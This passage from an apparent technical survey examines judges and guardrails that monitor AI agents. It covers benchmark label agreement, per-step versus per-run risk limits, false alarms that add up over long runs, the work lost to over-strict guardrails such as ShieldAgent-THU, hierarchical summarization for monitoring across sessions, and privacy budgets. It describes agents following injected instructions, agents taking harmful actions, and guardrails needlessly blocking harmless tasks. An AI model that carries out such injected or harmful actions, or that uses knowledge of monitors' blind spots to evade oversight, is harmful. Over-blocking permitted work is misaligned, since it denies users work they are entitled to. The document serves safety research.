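A separate test in the same paper gives more direct evidence that judges need history. It used attacks consisting only of ordinary system commands. Among nine ways of scoring single steps, each tried with three models, the best combination had an AUROC of 0.735. When a model instead scored each trajectory for departures from the agent's role, goal and evidence, the AUROC was at least 0.974. As with LatentRiskBench, the model in the better method was given both more information and a more specific question.

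### How much people agree

All these scores depend on labels, and people don't always agree on the labels. For HINTBench, three annotators independently decided whether to accept each of 1,147 candidate trajectories along with its labels. On average, any two annotators agreed 80.8% of the time. Because they accepted most candidates, they would have agreed about 58% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa and similar measures correct for this, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The value here was 0.54. If the annotators made mistakes independently, and each was as likely to accept a bad candidate as to reject a good one, 80.8% agreement would mean that each was right about 89% of the time.

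Wang and colleagues kept only trajectories that all three annotators accepted and dropped the 331 on which the annotators disagreed. This makes the labels more reliable but probably makes the benchmark easier than real work, where someone has to judge ambiguous trajectories too.

Agreement was higher for LatentRiskBench, whose two annotators reached a kappa of 0.90. Its cases come with explicit policies, which may leave less to interpretation than a general question about safety does.

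For ATBench, reviewers checked all 1,000 trajectories and changed only five of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts. But they were reviewing existing labels, which can make people less likely to disagree. Three other annotators independently labelled 50 unsafe trajectories. They matched the final label for the source of the risk 84.7% of the time, but the label for the agent's mistake only 67.3% of the time. Since all 50 were unsafe, this doesn't measure how often people would agree on whether a trajectory is safe. Small differences between judges, such as GPT-5.4's F1 of 76.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 75.0%, therefore mean little.

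Some evaluations use language models for most of the labelling. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 scenarios and classed 47.1% of episodes as unsafe on average. GPT-5.4 helped write the scenarios, played the user who pressured the agent, and served as the main judge. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of three other models and of people, which is a sensible precaution when one model has all three roles. Their software also records whether the agent called a tool on a list of unsafe ones. This record is more objective, but it can only identify harms that are visible in a single tool call.

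### Which harms have good tests

Single-step harm has by far the most test cases. LatentRiskBench now provides a good test of state-dependent harm, because the harmless twins prevent a judge from succeeding by distrusting certain actions. Combination harm has weaker coverage. LatentRiskBench includes 25 cases in which ordinary facts become sensitive when combined, and the judge caught 24 of them when given full information and 2 when given the action alone. CRA-Bench has many more such cases, but some have the shortcuts described above.

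None of these benchmarks measures budget harm with a known numerical limit. The split-payment test described earlier comes closer, but it concerns a prohibited transfer broken into smaller ones. The TraCeS experiments had a numerical limit, but they used simulated robots rather than judges that read transcripts.

Budget harm should be the easiest kind to test well, because software can add up the payments and label every run without annotators. A designer could start with pairs like the $9,300 and $8,900 runs, then vary how close the total is to the limit and how many harmless steps separate the payments. Adding harmless steps would also test how judges handle long runs, which these benchmarks barely do, since their runs average between about 8 and 24 steps or turns. If the judge had to report the total as well as a verdict, the designer could tell whether it had missed a payment, added incorrectly,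 or found the right total and ignored the limit.

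## What strict local limits cost in useful work

A judge that blocks every action satisfies any limit on harm, so safety figures mean little without a measure of how much work the agent can still do. Local limits can block legitimate work even when the judge makes no mistakes, because a limit on one step is often stricter than the limit on the whole run requires. The judge's mistakes add to this loss, especially in longer runs. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues note that constraints that must hold in every episode are safer than limits on averages but usually reduce the agent's reward.

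### Allowance that goes unused

Suppose the payments agent has one $3,000 invoice to pay, which arrives in chunk 2. The payment is well within the $9,000 limit for the episode. An equal split, even pacing and the remaining-budget rule all guarantee that limit, but they treat this payment very differently:

| Rule | Most the agent may send in chunk 2 | When it can pay the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the budget | $900 | Never |
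| Even pacing (what is left, divided by the chunks left) | $1,000 | Chunk 8 |
| Remaining budget | $9,000 | Chunk 2 |

Under even pacing, the limit after m chunks without spending is $9,000/(10 − m). This reaches $3,000 only when m is 7.

Suppose each chunk has a 10% chance of bringing a $3,000 invoice, so one arrives per run on average. Under the equal split, the agent can never pay one. Under even pacing, it can pay an invoice on arrival only if the invoice comes in the last three chunks, which happens 30% of the time. The remaining-budget rule lets the agent pay 98.5% of invoices on arrival and blocks only those that come after it has already paid three. If the suppliers are willing to wait, even pacing delays payments instead of preventing them, because the agent can send $3,000 in each of the last three chunks.

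The stricter rules don't make the total any safer, but pacing does keep money available for later. Suppose five optional $1,600 invoices arrive in chunks 1 to 5 and an urgent $2,000 invoice arrives in chunk 10. The remaining-budget rule allows the optional payments, which leaves $1,000, so it has to refuse the urgent one. The even-pacing rule refuses the optional payments when they arrive, because its limit has reached only $1,500 by chunk 5, and it can then allow the urgent one. Pacing also limits what a malfunctioning agent can spend before anyone notices. In the first chunk, the limit is $900 instead of $9,000.

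### Splitting a probability of failure

Some limits apply to the chance of a harm rather than its amount. For example, a company might accept a 1% chance that an agent leaks customer data during a 100-step run. A judge that evaluates one step at a time needs a limit for each step, which can be derived from Boole's inequality.

Let F₁, …, F₁₀₀ be the events that each step causes a leak. If any of them happens, the number of leaks is at least 1. The probability of at least one leak therefore can't exceed the average number of leaks, which is the sum of the steps' probabilities:

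P(F₁ or … or F₁₀₀) ≤ P(F₁) + … + P(F₁₀₀).

If every step has at most a 0.01% chance of a leak, the run has at most a 1% chance. This holds however the steps are related, so the designer doesn't have to assume that they are independent. But how much of the 1% the agent can actually use depends on that relationship:

| How leaks are related | Risk for the run at 0.01% per step | Equal limit per step that gives exactly 1% |
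|---|---|---|
| At most one leak per run | 1% | 0.01% |
| Independent | 0.995% | 0.01005% |
| Every step leaks or none does | 0.01% | 1% |

Boole's inequality is almost exact for independent leaks, but in the last row it gives a limit 100 times stricter than necessary. The last row could apply if the agent sometimes misreads the privacy policy at the start and then makes the same mistake throughout.

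If software stops the run at the first leak, no run has more than one, and the inequality becomes an equality, provided each step's probability includes the chance that the run gets that far. But in the example with the misread policy, all the risk is now at step 1. An equal split allows that step only 0.01% and gives the other 99% of the allowance to steps that carry no risk.

Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, used Boole's inequality to plan robot paths and spacecraft landings. They replaced the chance of any failure with the average number of failures, which adds up over steps like the cost in an ordinary CMDP. In one test, a simulated robot crossed a map with obstacles under risk limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. It failed in 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06% of 10,000 simulations, so it used most of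 the risk it was allowed. Boole's inequality explains only part of the gap between the limits and the failure rates, since the planner's own upper estimates of the risk (8.70%, 0.95% and 0.09%) were already below the limits.

*An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (2019) gives a tighter bound than Boole's inequality for systems whose random disturbances follow a normal distribution. No similarly convenient distribution describes a language model's mistakes.

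### Giving more risk to the steps that need it

Boole's inequality limits only the sum of the probabilities, so the steps don't need equal shares. In 2008, Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, proposed a way to find a better split:

1. Start with equal limits.
2. Find the best plan that keeps every step within its limit.
3. Where the plan takes less risk than a step allows, take back part of the unused risk.
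4. Share it equally among the steps whose limits are holding the plan back, then return to step 2.

The old plan still satisfies the new limits, so no round can make the best plan worse. The limits also never sum to more than the total. *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ayton and Levine, 2016), a tutorial on the method, uses the example of a racecar that must reach the finish line without hitting a wall. Such a car might gain a lot from driving close to the wall at a corner and nothing from doing so on a straight.

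Suppose an agent has a 1% risk limit over 100 steps, of which 90 read files, each with a 0.001% chance of causing a leak, and 10 send emails. An equal split allows each step 0.01%, which is too strict for some of the emails. If the first round moves 30% of the file reads' unused risk to the emails, a total of 0.243%, the limit for each email rises to 0.0343%. Moving all the unused risk would raise it to 0.091%, about nine times the equal share.

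Ono and Williams tested the method on 237 randomly generated control problems with a 5% risk limit. Their plans used an average control effort of 0.0906 and failed 3.78% of the time. Plans from an older, more conservative method used 0.3502 and failed less than 0.001% of the time. The older method used almost four times as much effort because it took hardly any of the permitted risk. However, it didn't split the risk limit equally under Boole's inequality, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction in effort came from setting unequal limits.

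Tightening a limit can have little effect on useful work when a safer alternative is available. Across 100 random maps, Ono and colleagues found that reducing the permitted risk from 1% to 0.01% lengthened the average planned path by 5.6%, from 82.58 to 87.21 units. For a simulated Mars landing, the same change increased the rover's drive after landing from about 638 metres to 646. At an intermediate limit of 0.1%, the landing plan's risk was 0.016%, because the planner had switched to a different landing site and no plan came closer to the limit. An agent that must either take an action or skip it can also leave some of its risk allowance unused. If the blocked action was the only way to finish, the agent can't complete the task at all.

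Risk allocation also needs reliable estimates of small probabilities. To be 95% confident that independent steps fail less than 0.01% of the time, a company would need to observe about 30,000 steps without a failure.

### False alarms add up over a run

Now suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless chunks, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it flags a harmless run of K chunks at least once is 1 − 0.98^K:

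| Chunks in the run | Harmless runs flagged at 2% per chunk | Rate per chunk that keeps the run's rate at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.20% |
| 50 | 64% | 0.04% |
| 200 | 98% | 0.01% |

A false alarm rate that looks low in a benchmark can therefore affect most harmless runs in use. The judge that did well on LatentRiskBench flagged 6% of the harmless twins. At that rate, it would flag about 95% of harmless runs with 50 independent checks. Claude Code's two-stage classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. If its mistakes were independent, it would still block something in about 10% of harmless sessions with 25 checked actions, and in nearly all harmless sessions with 1,438.

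The designer can raise the threshold for flagging a chunk, but the judge then misses more harm. Suppose the scores of harmless chunks follow a bell curve, and the scores of harmful chunks follow the same curve shifted up by three standard deviations. With a false alarm rate of 2% per chunk, the judge catches 83% of harmful chunks. With the 0.04% needed for a 50-chunk run, it catches 36%. The loss is smaller if the harm shows in several chunks. With five independent chances to catch the harm, the stricter judge would still catch about 89% of harmful runs.

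However, a judge's mistakes within a run are often related. If the judge mistakes a deployment script for something harmful and the agent uses that script throughout a run, it may flag all 50 chunks of that run and none in most others. If false alarms always affected every chunk of a run or none, a rate of 2% per chunk would also be 2% per run, and the designer wouldn't need to change the threshold. A designer who assumed the mistakes were independent would raise it unnecessarily, and the judge would miss more harm.

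Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, avoid having to assume anything about this by setting the threshold on whole runs. Their guardrail, DreamGuard, uses a small neural network to keep a summary of the run, predict the effect of each proposed action, and score both the immediate danger and the danger building up over time. To set the threshold, they record the highest score in each of n harmless runs, sort these scores, and choose number k from the bottom, where

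k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the target false alarm rate per run. (The brackets mean rounding up.) With 99 harmless runs and a target of 2%, k is 98. If a new harmless run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ordering, and only two of those are above the threshold. The guarantee needs at least 49 harmless runs for a 2% target, since with fewer the formula asks for a higher score than any in the data.

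The guarantee doesn't hold for other kinds of work. Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's thresholds on runs from the SafetyDrift benchmark, and it then flagged 3.7% of other harmless runs from that benchmark. That seems to be one of only 27 runs, so the true rate is uncertain. On three other benchmarks, the same thresholds flagged 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4% of harmless runs.

### What one blocked action costs

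A blocked action may cost very little if the agent can finish in another way. Tomashevskiy gives a bound on the total loss from a shield that replaces risky actions with safer ones. Let η be the highest probability that the shield intervenes at any step, and Δᵣ the most reward that one intervention can cost at that step. With a discount factor γ below 1, the loss is at most

η × Δᵣ / (1 − γ).

The proof adds up the expected losses at each step, each of which is at most ηΔᵣ. A loss t steps in the future is weighted by γᵗ, and these weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, sum to 1/(1 − γ).

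Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step of useful work, the shield intervenes in at most 2% of steps, and γ is 0.99. Without the shield, the agent's work is worth 100 points after discounting. The bound limits the loss from the shield to 0.02 × 1 / 0.01 = 2 points.

The proof assumes that an intervention affects the reward only at the step where it happens. It compares runs with and without the shield side by side, and treats their rewards as equal at every step where the shield doesn't intervene. That is reasonable if the agent skips one invoice and pays the next as usual, but not if the shield blocks the installation of software that every later step needs.

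In the worst case, an intervention ends all useful work. If the shield has a 2% chance of intervening at each step until it first does so, the agent's expected total falls from 100 points to about 33. The loss is 67 points rather than 2, even though the chance of intervention at each step is still at most 2% and an intervention still reduces that step's reward by at most 1 point. To cover this case, a bound has to replace Δᵣ with the largest loss an intervention can cause over the rest of the run. Here that is 100 points, so the bound becomes 200, which is more than the agent could earn without a shield and is no use to the designer.

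How the judge handles a block can therefore matter more than how often it blocks. A false alarm may add a few steps if the judge explains its objection and lets the agent try something else, but it becomes a failed task if the judge ends the run. As the table for independent mistakes shows, a long run has many chances for a false alarm.

### Task completion with StepGuard

Recent experiments measure the loss directly by letting agents work with a guardrail in place. For *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to check each tool call before it runs, using the user's request and the history so far. Much of its training data consists of runs that are identical up to a risky step. In one version the agent takes the harmful action, and in others it refuses or finds a safe alternative. Other examples use the same tools harmlessly, so that the model doesn't learn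 to distrust a tool for its name alone.

They then ran the same agent with different guardrails on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and AgentDyn test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests how it responds to harmful requests, and includes harmless tasks for comparison. In this table, "harm" is the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the first two benchmarks and a score for malicious actions on AgentHarm, and "tasks" is the percentage of harmless tasks completed:

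| Guardrail | AgentDojo harm | AgentDyn harm | AgentHarm harm | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDyn tasks | AgentHarm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 21.2 | 22.8 | 89.7 | 73.3 | 70.9 |
| TS-Guard | 6.2 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 92.8 | 70.0 | 58.4 |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 18.1 | 20.0 | 1.3 | 85.3 | 70.0 | 18.7 |
| StepGuard | 1.2 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 90.7 | 66.7 | 52.8 |

Zheng and colleagues report that StepGuard reduced successful attacks by 77.3% and lowered task completion by 2.8 points. These are averages over AgentDojo, where completion rose by a point, and AgentDyn, where it fell by 6.6. On AgentHarm, completion fell by 18.1 points, so the agent failed at about a quarter of the harmless tasks it would otherwise have finished. Zheng and colleagues call AgentHarm a harder case in which no guardrail offered a clearly good trade-off.

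ShieldAgent-THU had the lowest harm score on AgentHarm, but the agent it guarded completed fewer than one in five harmless tasks. The guardrail was much less effective on AgentDojo, where 18.1% of attacks still succeeded. A guardrail can therefore block far too much in one setting and still let many attacks through in another.

The most direct measurement of how extra strictness reduces useful work comes from two versions of StepGuard. Zheng and colleagues trained one with a standard method and the other with a balanced method, which gives more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the model is currently judging less accurately. On AgentDojo, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 85.3% of tasks with the standard version, compared with 1.2% and 90.7% with the balanced one. On AgentDyn, the figures were 9.0% and 60.0% with the standard version and 9.3% and 66.7% with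 the balanced one. In both cases, the standard version was stricter, with an attack success rate 0.3 percentage points lower and a task completion rate 5 to 7 points lower.

Differences of 0.3 points may be noise. But if we take the AgentDojo figures at face value and assume attacks and ordinary tasks are equally common, the stricter version is worth using only if a successful attack does at least 18 times as much damage as a completed task is worth. If only one run in 1,000 is an attack, that ratio rises to about 18,000. Benchmarks contain far more attacks than most agents meet in practice, so a guardrail that looks well balanced in a test may be much too strict in use.

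### Task completion with DreamGuard

Lin and colleagues also tested DreamGuard with a working agent, based on GPT-5.1, on 48 harmful and 52 harmless cases:

| Guardrail | Harmful cases handled safely (of 48) | Harmless tasks completed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| GuardAgent | 24 | 40 |
| PolicyGuard | 24 | 42 |
| TRACES | 27 | 47 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

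DreamGuard kept the agent from finishing two of the 49 harmless tasks it had completed without a guardrail. SafePred kept it from finishing 14 and was also less safe. So blocking more harmless work doesn't necessarily make the agent safer, and a better judge can improve safety while letting the agent finish more harmless tasks. However, DreamGuard's safety lead over TS-Guard is only three harmful cases.

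Lin and colleagues set α at 0.6 for this test, which allows false alarms on up to 60% of the harmless runs used for calibration. The threshold therefore did not guarantee the small loss of useful work seen on these 52 tasks.

Neither experiment measured long runs. StepGuard ran about four checks per AgentDojo task, and DreamGuard's test stopped each run after six steps, which leaves little time for false alarms to accumulate. Zheng and colleagues say that their evaluation doesn't cover longer workflows.

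### When strict limits are worth their cost

The best threshold depends on how bad the harm is. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, L the loss if the agent takes it and it is harmful, and b the value lost by blocking it when it is harmless. Blocking is better on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)b, or equivalently when

p > b / (b + L).

Suppose deleting some old records saves $100 of work. If a mistake can be repaired from a backup for $300, the judge should block the deletion only when the risk is above 25%. If the deletion is permanent and a mistake would cost $1 million, the judge should block it when the risk is above about 0.01%. Blocking at that threshold could be worthwhile even if nearly all the blocked deletions were harmless.

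A strict judge loses less useful work if it asks for approval instead of blocking actions. If a person's check costs $2 and is always right, it is worthwhile for the permanent deletion whenever the risk exceeds about 0.0002%. But people are much less reliable than that, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed, and they get worse as requests increase. A judge that asks about everything may therefore make people less likely to catch the few dangerous actions.

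A strict limit also makes sense when the judge can't measure costs accurately. Suppose the true cost of an action may be up to 1.5 times the estimate. To guarantee that the total stays within $9,000, the judge has to set the limit at an estimated $6,000. If the estimates are right, a third of the budget goes unused, but with a looser limit the total could exceed $9,000. Tomashevskiy's guarantee for the shield also depends on accurate cost estimates.

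Fixed limits work when nobody can keep a running total. If two agents share the $9,000 budget and can't communicate, giving each a limit of $4,500 keeps the total within it. But one may have to refuse a $5,000 payment while the other spends nothing. A shared counter in the payment software would avoid that refusal, but there may be no equivalent for agents run by different companies, or for harms such as disclosures that no software counts.

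These reasons justify strict limits on particular actions, but they don't justify raising the detection rate regardless of how many harmless runs are flagged. When Lin and colleagues removed the network's running summary from DreamGuard, it caught every harmful run in one benchmark but also flagged 73.7% of the harmless ones. Without the first stage of training, it again caught every harmful run but flagged 92.0% of the harmless ones. The full version caught 77.2% of the harmful runs, the lowest rate of the three, but it flagged only 9.8% of the harmless ones and was the only version that would have let an agent do most of its work.

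## Harm that builds up over many episodes

Suppose the payments agent's judge never makes a mistake, so every episode it passes stays within the $9,000 limit. The company runs one episode a day and has budgeted $200,000 for the month. If the agent sends $8,900 in each of 30 episodes, every episode passes and the month's total is $267,000. Episodes add up over a month just as chunks add up within an episode, so equal limits guarantee that the month stays within budget only if they are at most $6,666 per episode.

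Combination and state-dependent harms can also cross episodes. One agent may save confidential records in a shared folder on Monday, and another may email the file to a client on Friday. Agents usually start an episode without the previous conversation, but files, databases and stored memories remain. Azarafrooz (2026) points out in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* that a stored value often carries no record of where it came from. Harm may also appear only across a year of one person's conversations, or across everything a company's agents do. Misuse spread over several accounts is also harder to see in any single transcript.

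### Summarising the summaries

Nobody can read every transcript from a year, and a language model can't process them all at once. Anthropic faced this problem when it released "computer use", which lets Claude operate a computer by clicking and typing. A single request to click a button on a website can look the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

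In 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described Anthropic's solution:

1. A language model summarises each interaction, meaning one prompt and Claude's response. It reduces up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images to a few hundred, recording what the user wanted and any effects in the outside world.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks the activity down by type, discusses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
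3. The model assigns a level of harm, using written definitions and examples. Its instructions also tell it to flag plainly harmful use that no definition covers.
4. Staff read the flagged reports. If a reviewer agrees that a report suggests a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Confirmed violations can lead to a warning or a ban.

The compression makes the second step possible. If a user has 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each, the full transcripts total 30 million tokens, but summaries of 300 tokens each total only 90,000. A model given all the summaries at once could detect that the user had Claude click advertisements on 300 unrelated sites.

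Anthropic's staff compared the first-stage summaries with the originals and rated 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. These are good results for single-step harm but weaker evidence about harm that exists only in total, because a rater looking at one interaction can't know which details will matter later. "The user tested an advertisement link" may be a complete summary of one interaction, but if it leaves out the site's address, the second stage can't detect that the 300 sites were unrelated.

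Sumers and colleagues call the reports on users highly reliable but publish no detection or false alarm rates for them. Reviewers checked the underlying interactions only when a report suggested a violation, so this process also reveals little about harmful users whose reports looked innocent. The researchers present the method as early research, and the worst genuine misuse they had found was a few cases of advertising spam.

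Reports on single users can miss patterns that are visible only across users. Anthropic's Clio system looks for these patterns. According to Anthropic, it extracts attributes such as the topic from each conversation, groups similar conversations, describes each group without private details, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. This gives analysts an overview, whereas hierarchical summarization picks out individual users for review.

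### Later tests

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an outside test of hierarchical summarization in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, using language models to judge agents carrying out harmful tasks on a computer. The judges averaged 77% accuracy when they could read the agent's reasoning. Summarizing first improved detection by up to 13%, with larger gains for the newer of two judges. Tian and colleagues still considered the judges too unreliable to use alone. The study's measure doesn't count false alarms. Each task also had at most 15 steps by default, so the test doesn't show how well summaries work over hundreds of separate sessions.

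Azarafrooz tested detection across sessions, using the same model in three ways. One version judged each session separately, and another read the full log of incoming messages in a single pass. Both lost roughly half their detection rate on a harder set of cases in which single sessions revealed less. The log fitted easily within the model's context window, so truncation didn't cause the loss. The third version read only a buffer of the 50 fragments, drawn from all sessions, that seemed most informative. Only its detection rate held up on both sets.

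This fits the earlier evidence that judges miss more in long transcripts and that a short record can help. However, each set had only 54 scenarios, all the judges were Claude models, and Azarafrooz works for a company that sells AI security. A buffer of 50 can't hold every click from a click farm, although 50 similar clicks might be enough to raise suspicion of one.

### A risk budget for the whole organisation

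A summary can reveal a pattern, but it doesn't determine how much risk an organisation should accept. For that, Kaptein and colleagues propose a single budget for all of an organisation's agents. Let u be the usefulness of a task and v its violation score, read as the probability that the task breaks a policy. The organisation should

maximise E[sum of u over all tasks] subject to E[sum of v over all tasks] ≤ B.

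This is the average-cost constraint of a CMDP, with tasks in place of steps. A budget of B = 0.1 means the organisation tolerates an expected 0.1 violating tasks among those running at any moment.

Suppose the company's agents have 1,000 invoices and 100 contracts to process:

| Task | Number | Usefulness of each | Estimated risk of each | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 1,000 | 2 | 0.005% | 0.05 |
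| Contract | 100 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.10 |

Together they exceed the budget of 0.1. Kaptein and colleagues don't say which tasks to stop when this happens. If the estimates are right, it is best to favour tasks with the most usefulness per unit of risk. Invoices have four times as much as contracts, so the company should process all the invoices and 50 contracts, for a total usefulness of 2,500. Starting with the contracts would use the whole budget and yield only 1,000.

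The plan depends heavily on the risk estimates. If the true risk of an invoice is 0.05%, the expected number of violations from invoices alone is 0.5, five times the budget. Choosing tasks by their estimated risk makes the problem worse, because it favours tasks whose risk the software has underestimated. The estimates therefore have to be calibrated, meaning that about 1% of tasks scored at 0.01 violate a policy, and likewise for other scores.

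As with the risks of single steps, confirming such small probabilities takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the invoices' risk is no higher than 0.005%, the company would need about 60,000 correctly labelled runs without a violation. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem and say that labelled records don't yet exist at the necessary scale.

Defining v as the score of the task's last step can also miss earlier violations. The example policy against leaks gives a score above zero only when the proposed action sends data outside. If an agent emails confidential data at step 50 and then finishes by saving a local note, that policy scores the last step 0, and the leak adds nothing to the organisation's total. The sum would need to use the probability that a violation occurred anywhere in the run.

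Even with correct probabilities, the budget limits only the average. Many violations could still happen at once if one faulty update affected every agent. Kaptein and colleagues suggest tracking how an agent's scores change over repeated runs, which might reveal a gradual drift that no single run shows. This requires a baseline and a decision about how much drift is too much.

### Privacy loss, where the sums are exact

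Mathematicians have worked out exactly how to bound the total for one kind of harm, the loss of privacy. Suppose an agent answers managers' questions about customers, such as how many have missed a payment. A hundred overlapping answers can reveal a lot about a customer even if each one reveals little. Differential privacy limits how much the answers reveal in total by adding random noise to each one.

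A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of outputs S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

With ε = 0.1, including a person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so an observer learns little from the result about whether that person is in the data. The designer sets ε by choosing how much noise to add. For a count, Laplace noise with scale 1/ε is enough, because one person changes the true answer by at most 1.

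If the agent gives k answers with fresh noise each time, the factors multiply to e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε), so k releases at level ε have a total privacy loss of at most kε. For 100 releases at ε = 0.1, the bound is 10. Each release changes a probability by at most 10.5%, but all 100 together could change it by a factor of about 22,000.

Advanced composition gives a better bound for many releases. It allows the inequality to fail by a small amount δ′, which is added to the right-hand side, and replaces kε with

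ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is about 5.26 and the second about 1.05, for a total of about 6.3, compared with 10 for the simple sum. The bound is lower because some noisy answers make the wrong dataset look more likely, so the losses partly cancel. The first term allows for random variation, which grows with the square root of k, and the second for the average loss, which grows with k. With these values of ε and δ′, the simple sum gives the lower bound for up to 34 releases, and advanced composition does from 35.

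Both bounds still hold if the managers choose each question after seeing earlier answers, as long as the number of releases and their ε values are fixed in advance. But someone who sees a surprising answer may want a more precise one, and a privacy filter lets them choose its ε at that point. For simple composition, the filter is the remaining-budget rule with ε in place of dollars. With a budget of 1, after releases at 0.4 and 0.3, it refuses a release at 0.5 but allows one at 0.2. There are also filters with bounds as tight as those of advanced composition.

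The budget has to cover every release about the same people. If each monthly episode starts with a new budget of 1, every episode stays within its limit, but the simple bound for the year is 12.

### Harms without a unit

Privacy filters work because the designer knows ε before the release, can add up ε values by a known rule, and gets a bound that covers every way of combining the answers, including ways nobody has thought of. Few measures of harm have all three properties. Dollar amounts have the first two. Violation probabilities add up to an expected number of violations, but someone has to estimate them, whereas the designer can calculate ε from the noise. Even for privacy, the theory doesn't help when an agent emails a customer's exact record, because a disclosure without noise has no finite ε.

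Some harms aren't fully visible in the transcripts. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic and reasonable, but over many sessions they may make it harder for the person to consider other explanations. The harm would be a change in the person, and even complete transcripts can't establish whether the assistant caused it. Someone who becomes isolated while using an assistant may have turned to it because they were already becoming isolated.

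The effects of individual replies don't simply add up, so counting replies wouldn't measure this harm. Repeating a claim can make it more convincing, a later reply can correct an earlier one, and repeated use may also help the user. Li, Jiang and Liu therefore argue that researchers should specify a bad outcome and follow users over time. Their paper proposes research but reports no measurements. Developers have begun to act on the concern. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to help ChatGPT detect risk that emerges gradually.

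### What linking sessions costs

Linking sessions finds more harm, but it requires keeping and combining more data about people. A combined history can reveal an illness or a planned merger that no single conversation makes clear. The summaries are sensitive too, and Anthropic gives them the same access controls as the originals. Kaptein and colleagues similarly point out that audit logs contain the data they are meant to protect.

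Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for most business customers whose arrangements previously ruled out storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. By default, staff can't read the data, but approved reviewers can in some cases, such as when an automated system flags it. A log records each access.

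Many customers objected, especially those in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces an alternative in which customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system, in which OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Neither announcement reports how much harm its system detects.

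These designs limit who can read the data, but a system still has to store it and analyse it together. The protection also has exceptions. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers for some models, after written notice. In cases of severe risk, its staff may then read content that classifiers have flagged.

Wrong verdicts are another drawback, because a verdict on a person's history can close their whole account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures don't give a false alarm rate, because they cover bans for all reasons, including use from unsupported regions, and many people with a good case may not have appealed.

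Keeping data for longer lets a company catch slower harms. A rolling 30-day window eventually contains any pattern that takes less than 30 days, but never the whole of one that takes two months. If the company is tracking a known budget, it can delete the transcripts and keep only a total, which reveals much less. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a version of this for audit logs, with basic records kept permanently and the content held under stricter controls. But if the company later discovers a kind of harm it hadn't been counting, it can search for earlier cases only in the transcripts it kept.
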